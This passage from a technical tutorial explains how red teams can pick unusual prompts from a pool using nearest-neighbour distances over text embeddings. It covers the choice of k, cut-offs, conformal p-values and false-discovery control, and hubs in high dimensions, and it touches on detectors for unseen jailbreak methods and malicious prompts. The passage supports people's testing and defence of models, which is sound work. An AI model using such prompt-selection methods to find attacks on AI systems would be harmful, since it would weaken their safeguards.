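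They compared this with SSD+, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the neighbour method mistook 11% of unfamiliar images for familiar ones, compared with 17% for SSD+. On the much larger ImageNet, the error rates were 38% for the neighbour method and 63% for SSD+. Other general-purpose outlier scores did worse on the same CIFAR-10 embeddings, with error rates of 40% for the local outlier factor and 65% for an isolation forest. When the embeddings were not scaled to length 1, the neighbour method's error rate on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points.

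Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, so the size of the reference set can't explain the fourfold difference in k. The two datasets also have different classes and trained encoders, which enter the textbook formula only through d and the missing constant.

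When they reduced the reference set to a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k fell in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, and the error rate rose only from 38% to 39%. With an intrinsic dimension of 10, the textbook formula would have reduced k only to about 270. The familiar and unfamiliar images probably differed so much in density that the extra noise at k = 10 did little harm, so keeping the ball the same size mattered most.

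Sun and colleagues also found that r_k and the mean distance to k neighbours performed about equally well when each used its own best k. A team can therefore choose between the two scores based on how it wants to treat near-copies.

They could compare values of k because they had a measure of success, which a red team with an unlabelled pool usually lacks. *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka et al., 2025) notes that without labelled anomalies, k cannot be chosen in the usual way, by testing each value on held-out data. A team could use its past failures as labels, but it would then choose the k that best finds failures like those it already knows.

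### Letting k vary

Some methods set k separately for each group or each point. To order test inputs for classifiers, Li and colleagues set k to a fixed share of each class. That share is α/√N, where N is the number of training examples and α is a constant. For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, their default of α = 0.3 gives a k of about 7. Their results changed by no more than 2% when they varied α from 0.1 to 3 (k from about 2 to 67).

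Part of this stability may come from the score Li and colleagues use. It mainly compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the closest rival class, and changing k moves both distances in the same direction. A ranking by r_k alone has no second distance to offset the change. Li and colleagues say their method does not apply directly to generative systems, which have no predicted class, but a red team could still use the proportional rule when it scores each topic separately.

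Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show that accuracy can fall when k is too large for a small group. They detect faulty machines from sound recordings by dividing a recording's distance from a normal example by the average distance between that example and its K nearest neighbours. For most of their data, each machine had 990 normal recordings from one set of conditions and only 10 from another. A fixed K worked best at 1 or 2. At larger values, accuracy generally fell until the division hardly helped. They traced the decline to neighbours from outside the local cluster.

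Their remedy is to look for a jump in each example's sorted neighbour distances. For the point 10.1, the distances begin 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 3.9. The largest relative jump is from 0.2 to 0.9, so the neighbourhood would stop at three neighbours. The full method also smooths the sequence and has special rules for sparse regions. The rule is useful mainly because it makes the choice of K less critical, with stable results across a wide range of maximum K. It raised the average score only slightly, from 65.90% with a fixed K of 2 to 66.09%. It doesn't help with masking, because it stops at the edge of a group of near-copies, so the copies still look crowded.

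Niihori and colleagues describe a rule with the opposite effect. It calculates a score at many values of k and keeps the highest for each point. Raw distances would always favour the largest k, so the score includes a correction:

score = ln r_k − (ln k)/d

This score equals −(ln density)/d plus a constant, so it ranks points by k-nearest-neighbour density even when their k differs. Among the ten points, 6.2 stays first. If the four prompts at 30.0 to 30.3 are added to the pool, their scores peak at k = 4 and they move to the top, so the rule finds the masked group. However, it still selects all four and needs an estimate of d. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also gives ordinary prompts more chances to look unusual. Niihori and colleagues correct for this with a statistical test that accounts for the choice of k.

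Zhao and Lai propose another adaptive rule. It counts the reference points within a fixed radius of x and sets k to that count raised to the power 4/(d + 4), so k is smaller where data are sparse. In ten dimensions, a prompt with 1,000 points inside the radius would get k = 7, and one with 20 would get k = 2. If the count is below a minimum, the rule sets the density to zero. This improves the estimate of the whole distribution, but it would give the most isolated prompts identical scores, so a red team could not rank them.

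A red team can fix k before computing any neighbour results, which makes the choice easier to explain and stops researchers from trying many values and reporting the one that looks best. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, did this with k = 10 and planned to report k = 1 and k = 50 as checks. For a pool of tens of thousands of prompts without duplicates, a main value between 10 and 50 is a reasonable start. Sun and colleagues set k to 0.1% of the reference set for CIFAR-10 and roughly that share for ImageNet. At 0.1%, k would be 10 for 10,000 prompts and 50 for 50,000. None of these experiments selected prompts from a fixed pool, so the range is provisional.

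### Checking whether the selection is stable

A team can find out how much its choice of k matters by selecting the same number of prompts, b, at several values and comparing the lists:

overlap = (number of prompts on both lists) / b

Comparing the prompts selected with different values of k takes little extra computation, since one search for the 50 nearest neighbours also provides the distances for every smaller k. If a team picks 500 prompts from 50,000, two unrelated lists would share about 1% of their prompts. If the lists for two values of k overlap by 90%, switching between them changes only 50 of the 500 prompts.

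The overlap also depends on the budget. Of the ten points, the top two at k = 2 are 6.2 and −0.1, and at k = 4 they are −0.1 and 1, so the overlap is 50%. The top five are the same at both values of k.

When the overlap is low, the team can look for the cause by splitting the reference set into two random halves, halving k, and ranking the candidates against each half. If the two rankings disagree, the cause is probably noise, and a larger k may help. If they agree, the pool probably contains small groups that look crowded at one k and isolated at another.

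A ranking can be stable across values of k and still be wrong. Tran used neighbour distances to try to tell an unfamiliar collection of skin images from a familiar one. The chance that an image from the unfamiliar collection scored higher than one from the familiar collection was 42% at k = 1 and 41% at both k = 10 and k = 50, all below the 50% expected by chance. The encoder had been trained to make the two collections hard to tell apart, and no choice of k could correct for that.

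Prompts that appear on every list are the safest choices to run first, because their selection doesn't depend on k. Prompts that appear only at larger values of k often belong to a small group, so a tester can read them together and run one from each group.

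## Percentile cut-offs and fixed distances

After ranking its prompts, a team has to decide how many to select. A fixed-distance cut-off selects every prompt whose isolation score exceeds a set number of distance units. A percentile cut-off selects every prompt whose score exceeds a chosen percentile of a set of scores. On the ten points, with k = 2, a fixed distance of 1.5 and a top-30% cut-off both select 6.2, −0.1 and 3. If every distance in the pool doubled, the fixed distance would select six points, while the top 30% would still be the same three.

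### The fixed-distance definition

*Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets* (Knorr and Ng, 1998) defines an outlier as a point for which at least a share p of the data set lies farther away than a distance D. If p is 80% and D is 1.5, at least eight of the ten points must be more than 1.5 away from an outlier. A point is at distance zero from itself, so an outlier can have at most one other point within 1.5, which is equivalent to r_2 > 1.5. In general, the definition selects points with r_k > D, where k = n(1 − p) and n is the size of the data set. As Ramaswamy and colleagues noted, these points are the top of the ranking by r_k, whatever the value of D.

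Knorr and Ng's examples show how much D depends on the data. They used a D of 29.7 for 1994 and 26.3 for 1996 to find unusual ice hockey players from their points, penalty minutes and plus-minus statistic (a measure of how a team scores while the player is on the ice). They used 5 for games played, goals and shooting percentage, and 0.447 for five statistics rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They said that finding suitable values might take many rounds of trial and error, and left the choice to a human expert.

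They also proved that their definition can reproduce the familiar rule that a value from a bell curve is an outlier if it is at least three standard deviations from the mean. This requires a p of 99.88% and a D of 0.13 standard deviations, so the right D depends on the spread of the data even when the shape of the distribution is known exactly.

### Encoders use different scales

Scaling every vector to length 1 limits distances to between 0 and 2, but the typical distances within that range vary widely between encoders. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. With one encoder, only 17.5% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8 (a distance of at most about 0.63), while with another, 84.5% did. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

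The encoders agreed much better on which pairs were more similar. Their rank correlations with the human ratings were all between 0.81 and 0.86. Even so, any two encoders disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of the possible comparisons. A percentile cut-off corrects for the difference in scale, but two encoders can still select different prompts.

A simple conversion between encoders may not work either. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) measured the similarity of 18,785 pairs of idiom definitions with both an OpenAI encoder and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The cosine was usually higher with Qwen, though lower for some pairs, and the difference was 0.01 at the 10th percentile and 0.21 at the 90th. Adding a constant to the old threshold would therefore misclassify many pairs.

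A red team that changes encoders can expect comparisons between large-group averages to hold more often than rankings of individual prompts. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared three ways of generating patient descriptions and re-embedded all 15,000 with a second encoder. The average similarities rose, but the three methods stayed in the same order.

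Tacheny fits an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human rating scale. Before the conversion, 29% to 73% of the pairs scoring above 0.8 also had human ratings of at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. After it, the share was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders. This makes a fixed threshold much easier to transfer between encoders, but it requires rated pairs, and the converted values did not match ratings collected under different instructions.

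### Distances shrink as the reference set grows

A fixed distance can also stop working when the encoder stays the same, because neighbours get closer as a reference set grows. By the density formula, k / (n × r_k^d) stays constant if the density around a prompt does, so

r_k ∝ (k/n)^(1/d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension. With k fixed, r_k shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d):

| Growth of the reference set | Fall in r_k, d = 2 | Fall in r_k, d = 10 | Fall in r_k, d = 50 |
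|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 29% | 7% | 1% |
| 10 times | 68% | 21% | 5% |
| 100 times | 90% | 37% | 9% |

With k and the cut-off distance D fixed, doubling the reference set halves the maximum density a prompt can have and still pass. This is true in any dimension, even though the distance to the kth neighbour shrinks less in high dimensions. A team that adds every test to its reference set will therefore find that the same cut-off selects fewer and fewer prompts, even if the new candidates are as varied as the old ones.

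Knorr and Ng's original definition largely avoids this drift because it fixes the share p instead of k. As the data set grows, k grows in proportion and r_k stays about the same. The drift appears when a team keeps k fixed, for example at 10, and reuses an old D.

### What a percentile preserves, and its price

A percentile cut-off depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing r_k with its square, its logarithm or minus the estimated density leaves the same prompts above the 99th percentile. Applying any increasing transformation to the distances before finding r_k also selects the same prompts, because the k-th nearest neighbour stays the same. The mean neighbour distance is less robust, since switching between Euclidean and cosine distance can change how it ranks the prompts.

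The disadvantage of a percentile cut-off is that it selects a fixed share of the candidate pool, however unusual the prompts are. The top 1% of 50,000 prompts is 500 prompts, even if the whole pool consists of routine requests. If the pool contains 2,000 prompts of a new kind, the cut-off still selects only 500 and leaves out at least 1,500 of the new ones.

### A budget or a false-alarm rate

A percentile cut-off taken from the candidates' scores fixes how many candidates are selected, while one taken from reference scores fixes the false-alarm rate. This rate is the share of ordinary prompts, meaning those drawn from the same source as the reference set, that are selected by mistake. For example, a team can score a sample of reference texts and select every candidate that scores above the sample's 95th percentile. About 5% of ordinary candidates will exceed that cut-off, so a pool of 10,000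 ordinary candidates will yield about 500 selections.

Unlike a budget, the number of selections now varies with the pool. Suppose that 80% of unusual prompts score above the 95th reference percentile. A pool of 10,000 would then give these results on average:

| Unusual prompts in the pool | Selected by taking the top 5% of the pool | Selected by the 95th reference percentile | Ordinary prompts among those selected by the reference percentile |
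|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 (100%) |
| 200 | 500 | 650 | 490 (75%) |
| 3,000 | 500 | 2,750 | 350 (13%) |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off selects about 5% of the ordinary prompts. When unusual prompts are scarce, these false alarms can make up most of the selection. Raising the cut-off to the 99th reference percentile would reduce the false alarms in the all-ordinary pool to about 100, but it would also miss more of the unusual prompts.

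Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a 99th-percentile cut-off on image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on simulated radar images with added noise, then measured r_k between the classifiers' internal vectors for k = 1, 10 and 100. The cut-off flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images of the same kind, close to the intended 1%. It also flagged all 7,200 photographs of objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. It flagged between 45% and 94% of simulated radar images without the added noise, although the classifiers still identified most of these images correctly. A cut-off can therefore stay close to its intended false-alarm rate without identifying the inputs on which a model will fail.

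### Scoring the reference texts

The false-alarm rate is correct only if the team scores reference texts the same way it scores candidates. If each reference text counts as its own neighbour, the reference scores will be too low, and so the cut-off will be too.

Leave-one-out scoring avoids this by measuring each reference text only against the others. Suppose the ten points are the reference set and the team uses the second-highest reference score as its cut-off. With leave-one-out scoring and k = 2, the cut-off is 2.1. If each point counts as its own neighbour, the cut-off falls to 1.1. A new candidate at 4.3 has neighbours at 3 and 6.2, so its r_2 is 1.9, and the team would wrongly select it if it used the lower cut-off.

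A small difference remains, because each reference text has n − 1 possible neighbours and each candidate has n. With thousands of reference texts, this hardly matters. For an exact match, a team can temporarily add the candidate to the reference set while rescoring the reference texts, so that every text has n possible neighbours. This takes little extra computation, because a reference text's score changes only if the candidate is one of its k nearest neighbours.

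The team can also split the reference texts into two groups, search for neighbours only in one, and use the other to calculate the cut-off. This is simpler, but it leaves fewer texts for each purpose, and a different random split can change which candidates the team selects. With either method, the team should prepare the reference texts and candidates in the same way. If it removes near-duplicates from the candidates but leaves thousands among the reference texts, the reference scores will be too low.

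### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how extreme a candidate's score is compared with the scores of reference texts. For a candidate and m held-out reference scores,

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (m + 1)

If 4 of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the candidate's, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If none are, it is 0.001, the smallest possible value with 999 scores. Selecting every candidate with a p-value of at most 0.05 is nearly the same as using the 95th reference percentile, but adding 1 to both counts makes the guarantee exact for any number of held-out scores.

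The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If a candidate is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any position among the m + 1 scores, provided there are no ties. The chance that it is among the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. Ties can only make the p-value larger, which makes a false alarm less likely. This holds for any distribution and any score, however poor. A poor score will miss unusual prompts, but it will not produce extra false alarms on average.

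The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping an ordinary candidate with any held-out reference text would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The condition applies only to the held-out scores and the ordinary candidates, so the unusual candidates need not follow any common distribution (*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, 2026).

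A red team can easily break this condition. If the reference set consists of English messages from March and the candidates include Portuguese messages from October, many routine requests may get small p-values. If an attacker model wrote the candidates, hardly any of them come from the same source as user traffic, so small p-values may only reflect that difference in source. To find new kinds of attack, the team needs a reference set of known attacks.

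In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used such a set to detect attacks from unfamiliar methods. They calculated a separate p-value for each known method and treated a stream of prompts as new only when it fit none of them. Their score measures distance from the average of each method's prompts, adjusted for spread, but the same rule would work with neighbour distances. They fixed the score before calculating any p-values, because adjusting it to suit the held-out scores would break exchangeability.

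Qian and colleagues also warn that a guarantee for one prompt does not cover a whole stream, because small p-values will eventually occur by chance. Their detector therefore averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only when the average stays high for three prompts in a row. It detected 46% of unseen methods, compared with 65% for a detector that accumulated evidence over the entire stream.

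### How many held-out scores are enough

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible sets of held-out scores, but a team usually has only one set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how much the actual rate can vary. With a 10% target, the actual rate has a real chance of exceeding 15% if there are 100 held-out scores, but is very unlikely to exceed 12% if there are 1,600. Stricter targets need more scores because fewer scores lie near the cut-off. With a 1% target, the actual rate still has a good chance of exceeding 1.5% even with 1,600 scores.

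Their formula can also estimate the number of false alarms. For 10,000 ordinary candidates and a 5% target, the average is about 500, with a standard deviation that depends on the number of held-out scores:

| Held-out scores | Average false alarms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 500 | 155 |
| 999 | 500 | 72 |
| 9,999 | 500 | 31 |

With 199 held-out scores, a team could easily get 350 or 650 selections from a completely ordinary pool. Very high percentiles are even harder to estimate. With only 1,000 held-out scores, the 99.9th percentile depends almost entirely on the highest one or two. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues, 2026) used the 99.9th percentile of distances based on five neighbours to detect unusual activity in phone logs. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 1%, a much looser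 standard than the 0.1% that the percentile implies.

Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for at least a chosen share of possible held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out scores, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The correction better protects the team against an unlucky set of held-out scores, but the team will miss more of the unusual prompts.

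### Controlling false discoveries

When each selected prompt needs an expensive test, a team may care more about the share of its selections that are ordinary. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a target α when testing c candidates:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with α × i / c.
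3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is no higher than this limit.
4. Select the first i candidates.

If no p-value is below its limit, the procedure selects nothing. In a pool of 10,000 completely ordinary prompts, every selection is a false discovery, so a 10% target gives at least a 90% chance of selecting nothing. A cut-off at the 95th reference percentile would select about 500 prompts from that pool.

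All the p-values use the same held-out scores, so they are not independent. If those scores are unusually low, every candidate looks more extreme. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in controlling false discoveries. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls them under this dependence, although its guarantee is again an average over possible held-out sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* bounds the proportion of false discoveries itself, not just its average.

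The procedure can require very many held-out scores. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 50 so unusual that each scores higher than every held-out text. With 999 held-out scores, these 50 all get a p-value of 0.001, and about 10 ordinary prompts will get the same value by chance. At a 10% target, the limit reaches 0.001 only at the 100th candidate. Only about 60 prompts have a p-value that low, so the procedure will usually select nothing. With 9,999 held-out scores, the smallest p-value is 0.0001, and the limit reaches it at the 10th candidate. The procedure will then select all 50 unusual prompts and about five ordinary ones.

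### A test on malicious prompts

In *Full conformal novelty detection* (2026, first released in 2025), Lee, Popov and Ren applied false-discovery control to prompts for language models. Their method uses the full reference set both to build the score and to judge how extreme a candidate is, so it does not need to split the set.

Instead of p-values, the method uses e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 for an ordinary candidate, so a high value is evidence that the candidate is unusual. Candidates below a cut-off calculated from the data have an e-value of 0. For those above it,

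e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of reference scores at or above the cut-off)

If 20 of 100 candidates and 39 of 2,000 reference texts reach the cut-off, each of the 20 candidates has an e-value of 2,001/40, or about 50. Selecting i candidates from c requires each to have an e-value of at least c / (α × i). With a target α of 10%, that threshold is 50, so all 20 can be selected. This fits the target because about 2% of reference texts reach the cut-off, so about 2 of 100 ordinary candidates should too, or 10% of the 20 selected.

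E-values have an advantage when the method chooses a different score for each candidate. This can make the p-values depend on one another in ways that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not allow for. Lee and colleagues gave a small example in which that procedure had a false discovery rate of 60% with a target of 50%. Their e-value procedure controls the rate however the e-values depend on one another. A red team that tries several encoders and values of k, then uses whichever makes each prompt look most isolated, would need this protection. It would also have to follow the paper's rules for choosing scores, because picking the highest e-value for each prompt would invalidate the guarantee.

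Each run of the experiment used 2,000 benign prompts as the reference set, and another 80 benign prompts and 20 malicious ones as candidates. Lee and colleagues combined three encoders with four sizes of isolation forest to score prompts in 12 ways. They reduced every embedding to 40 dimensions before scoring it. For each candidate, the method combined the three scores that seemed likely to produce the most discoveries. Lee and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times for each of four targets: 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

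The false discovery rate stayed below every target. The method also found nearly as many malicious prompts as the best single score, which Lee and colleagues could identify only after seeing the results. It generally found more of them than methods that split the reference set did, even when those methods used their own best score.

This is good evidence that false-discovery control can work with prompt embeddings, but it doesn't test neighbour distances, because all 12 scores came from isolation forests. The conditions were also favourable. Lee and colleagues drew the reference prompts and the benign candidates at random from the same collection, so exchangeability held by design. Malicious prompts made up a fifth of the candidates, while unusual ones may be much rarer in a red team's pool. They note that in practice, benign prompts collected from selected people may differ from those of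 general users. They provide a version of the method that corrects for this, but it requires knowing how much more or less likely each prompt is in the new population.

### When to use a fixed distance

A fixed distance is better for removing near-duplicates, because whether two prompts are close enough to count as the same test does not depend on how many other duplicates the pool contains. A rule that merged the closest 5% of prompts would delete useful tests from a clean pool and leave most of the copies in a pool where half the prompts came from one template. To set the distance, a team can read pairs of prompts at several distances and find where they stop being interchangeable. It should repeat this check whenever it changes encoders, because the same threshold gave very different results with Tacheny's six encoders.

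Fixed distances are also useful for comparing rounds of red-teaming. A team can set D at the 95th percentile of held-out reference scores, as Sun and colleagues did for images, and keep D, k, the encoder and the reference set the same in every round. If 6% of the prompts exceed D in one round and 11% in the next, a larger share of the attacker's prompts are unlike those in the reference set. Taking the top 5% of each round would not show this increase, because it selects the same share of prompts every time.

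Scores from different rounds aren't comparable if the team adds each round's prompts to the reference set, because the scores will fall as the set grows. A team that also needs an up-to-date record of what it has tested can keep two reference sets, a growing one for choosing the next tests and a frozen one for comparing rounds.

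## Why Euclidean distance weakens in high dimensions

Every score and cut-off described so far works only if isolated prompts are noticeably farther from their neighbours than ordinary prompts are. This is usually true in one or two dimensions. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and at that scale the distances between random points become nearly equal. Some points also appear in far too many neighbour lists, while others appear in none. How much this harms a red team depends on the structure of its embeddings, which a few quick checks can reveal.

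### Distances become nearly equal

The first problem is the concentration of distances. Kevin Beyer and colleagues gave the standard condition for it in 1999. Take the variance of the distance between two random points and divide it by the square of the average distance. If this ratio falls to zero as dimensions are added while the number of points stays fixed, the farthest point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. For any margin ε, however small,

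P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1

Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán proved the converse in 2009: if the ratio does not fall to zero, distances do not concentrate. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) uses this result.

Independent coordinates with similar spreads meet the condition. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of d similar terms, one for each coordinate, with some mean μ and variance σ². Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the consequences:

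average distance ≈ √(d × μ) and standard deviation ≈ σ / (2√μ)

The average grows with the number of dimensions, but the standard deviation does not. If each coordinate follows a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), μ is 2 and σ² is 8. The average distance is then about √(2d), with a standard deviation near 1:

| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Increase in volume when the radius grows by 10% |
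|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 42% | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 23% | 2.6 times |
| 300 | 24.5 | 1.00 | 4% | 3 × 10¹² times |
| 768 | 39.2 | 1.00 | 2.6% | 6 × 10³¹ times |

With 10,000 such points in 768 dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 36 away and its farthest is about 42.5 away. In three dimensions, the farthest would be dozens of times as far away as the nearest. Distances still vary little after the vectors are scaled to length 1. Random directions in 768 dimensions are about 1.41 apart, with a relative spread of 1.8%.

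When distances are this similar, a small error can change which points are nearest. Lopez Fune generated 500 random points from each of seven distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, and then moved them slightly. The neighbour lists from before and after the move overlapped less as the number of dimensions grew. For real prompts, a typing error or a different version of the encoder might cause a similar small movement.

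Density is a poor number to report, as the last column of the table shows. In 768 dimensions, a 1% error in r_k changes the estimated density by a factor of about 2,000. A team should therefore report distances or their logarithms, and should not describe one prompt as a certain number of times rarer than another.

### Hubs and antihubs

Each point has k neighbours, so a point appears in k neighbour lists on average, but some points appear in many more than others. A hub is a point that appears in very many lists, and an antihub is one that appears in none. Among the ten points on a line, with k = 2, the point 10.2 appears in four lists, while 6.2 and 11.0 appear in none. These two antihubs also have the highest local outlier factors, so on a line, being an antihub is good evidence that a point is unusual.

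In high dimensions the evidence is much weaker, because antihubs become common. Miloš Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain how they arise among Gaussian points. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A vector slightly shorter than average is therefore a little closer to every other point, and a longer one is a little farther from every other point. These small differences have a large effect on who appears in whose list. For 10,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, a rough calculation gives:

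| Squared length of the vector | Expected number of 5-neighbour lists that include it |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | about 40 |
| 1 standard deviation below average | about 5 |
| Average | about 0.5 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | about 0.04 |
| 2 standard deviations above average | about 0.002 |

Roughly half the points appear in no nearest-neighbour list. Deleting the hubs would not help because, as Salvy and colleagues note, the next most central points would replace them.

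Ranking these points by their isolation score, r_5, would be almost the same as ranking them by length. A vector in the last row of the table is about 1.0 farther from everything than an average vector is, while chance moves its r_5 by only about 0.1. A vector can be this long just because hundreds of its coordinates are each slightly larger than usual. If embeddings behaved like this, the top-ranked prompts might have no feature that a reader would recognise as unusual.

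Real embeddings are less extreme, but they do have hubs. Salvy and colleagues measured 16 combinations of image collections and encoders, and one collection of music. Without hubs, fewer than 1% of points would be missing from every 5-neighbour list. In the least affected image combination, 10% were missing, and the most frequent 1% of points appeared more than four times as often as the average point. In the worst, bedroom photographs with an older encoder, 31% were missing and the top 1% appeared almost 17 times as often as average. In the music collection, 9% of points were missing from every list.

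Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs among texts. They took 50,000 excerpts of 20 words from each of three collections and represented each excerpt by a language model's internal vector for the last token, repeating this with five models. They counted an excerpt as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of the 10-neighbour lists, ten times the average. With the model Pythia, one collection had 404 hubs, and the excerpts that had them as neighbours were mostly about unrelated things. These models were trained to predict the next word. Encoders trained on pairs of texts may behave better, although Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier evidence of hubs in sentence embeddings too.

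Hubs in the reference set can make a rare prompt look ordinary. A hub is fairly close to many prompts that it does not resemble, so it lowers their isolation scores. If the five nearest neighbours of a new kind of attack are all hubs, r_5 mainly measures the attack's distance from a few generic texts.

### Why switching to cosine does not remove hubs

In the Gaussian example, hubs arise from differences in vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) confirmed in *Down with the Hierarchy* that cosine helps in this case. They built search graphs from random Gaussian vectors with up to 1,536 dimensions and counted how often searches visited each point. Visits became increasingly concentrated on a few points as dimensions were added when they used Euclidean distance, but not dramatically so with cosine, even at 1,536 dimensions.

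Gaussian vectors are a special case, however, because scaling them to length 1 spreads them evenly over a sphere. The surface of a sphere has no centre or edge, so no point is more likely than another to be a near neighbour. Salvy and colleagues found no hubs among such points, even though their distances still concentrate. They trace hubs to changes in density. A point's neighbours lie mostly on its more crowded side, so the points there appear in more neighbour lists. Embeddings of real texts are crowded in some directions and sparse in others, so hubs remain after scaling.

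Across the data that Salvy and colleagues tested, scaling to length 1 reduced the average share of antihubs from 20% to 12%. The results for language models varied widely. The table gives the figures from Nielsen and colleagues for one of their three text collections:

| Model | Hubs, original vectors | Hubs, length 1 | Most lists for one hub, original vectors | Most lists for one hub, length 1 |
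|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 156 | 887 | 455 |
| Mistral | 292 | 201 | 2,723 | 596 |
| OPT | 181 | 180 | 700 | 707 |
| Llama | 85 | 34 | 279 | 164 |
| Olmo | 41 | 41 | 220 | 220 |

Scaling made almost no difference for OPT and Olmo, probably because their vectors already had nearly equal lengths. Many encoders already scale their vectors, so the hubs that a red team finds are often those that remain after scaling.

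### When a few coordinates dominate

Some coordinates of an embedding can also vary much more than others. Suppose five of 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of 20 and the other 763 have a standard deviation of 1. The five contribute 5 × 400 = 2,000 to the total variance and the rest contribute 763, so less than 1% of the coordinates account for 72% of the average squared distance. If those five mainly reflect a prompt's length or formatting, the most isolated prompts will be the ones with unusual lengths or formatting.

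Scaling each vector to length 1 does not correct this, because the same five coordinates also dominate the dot product and the vector's length. The relative spread of distances won't reveal the problem either. In this example it is about 23%, which looks much better than 2.6%, but it is that high only because the distance depends on so few coordinates.

Sun and colleagues found evidence of a related problem in image classifiers, where unfamiliar images can produce very large values in some coordinates of the internal vector. When they limited those values before measuring neighbour distances, the share of unfamiliar images that the method mistook for familiar ones fell from 38% to 26%.

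Vectors can also be uneven because they all share a direction. Lopez Fune included distributions with no negative coordinates, such as Poisson counts with a mean of 3. Two unrelated vectors of this kind have a cosine of about 0.75, which would suggest close similarity if the vectors were centred on zero. The shared part doesn't show how two prompts differ. Removing it brings all the cosines close to zero and makes the concentration visible.

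### The number of dimensions that matter

Distances are often more useful for embeddings than for random Gaussian vectors. The texts in a pool are related to one another, so the intrinsic dimension of their vectors may be far lower than the number of coordinates. If points vary in only ten directions, placing them in a 768-dimensional space leaves every distance unchanged, and the relative spread stays at 23%. Salvy and colleagues report that hubs also depend on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates.

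Clusters also help keep distances informative. When a pool contains distinct topics, Beyer's condition can fail because the gap between within-topic and between-topic distances need not shrink as dimension grows. A prompt's nearest neighbours are likely to share its topic, and their distances can be meaningful even if the distances to other topics are all about the same.

Adding dimensions can even make an unusual prompt easier to find, provided that the new dimensions carry information about what makes it unusual. Suppose ordinary prompts are Gaussian points, and compare two rare prompts:

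- The first differs from the average by one standard deviation in every one of 768 coordinates. Its typical distance from ordinary prompts is √(2 × 768 + 768), or 48.0, while ordinary prompts are 39.2 apart. With a standard deviation near 1, that gap is unmistakable. In three dimensions, the same difference per coordinate would give 3.0 against 2.4, which is easy to miss.
- The second differs by five standard deviations in three coordinates and not at all in the other 765. Measured on those three coordinates alone, it is about 9.0 from ordinary prompts, which are 2.4 apart. Measured on all 768, it is 40.1 away, compared with 39.2.

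Having many dimensions makes the first prompt easier to detect and the second almost undetectable. High dimension therefore weakens Euclidean distance most when only a few coordinates contain the relevant difference and the rest add noise. A red team could easily face this problem with a general-purpose encoder, because it records a prompt's subject, style, language and length along with whatever makes the prompt a new kind of attack.

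### How neighbour distances perform on text

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2026) tested whether simple methods can still find unusual texts in embeddings from large language models. They built 12 datasets from collections of news, emails, film reviews, text messages, paper abstracts and encyclopedia entries. In each, they treated some categories as ordinary and others as unusual. In the newsgroup data, for instance, for-sale notices were unusual. The reference set contained only ordinary texts, and the test set contained both.

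They produced 33 embeddings of every text by combining different language models with different ways of merging token vectors. Of these, 27 had 4,096 coordinates. They then compared ten detection methods, including r_k with k = 3 and three methods based on training a neural network:

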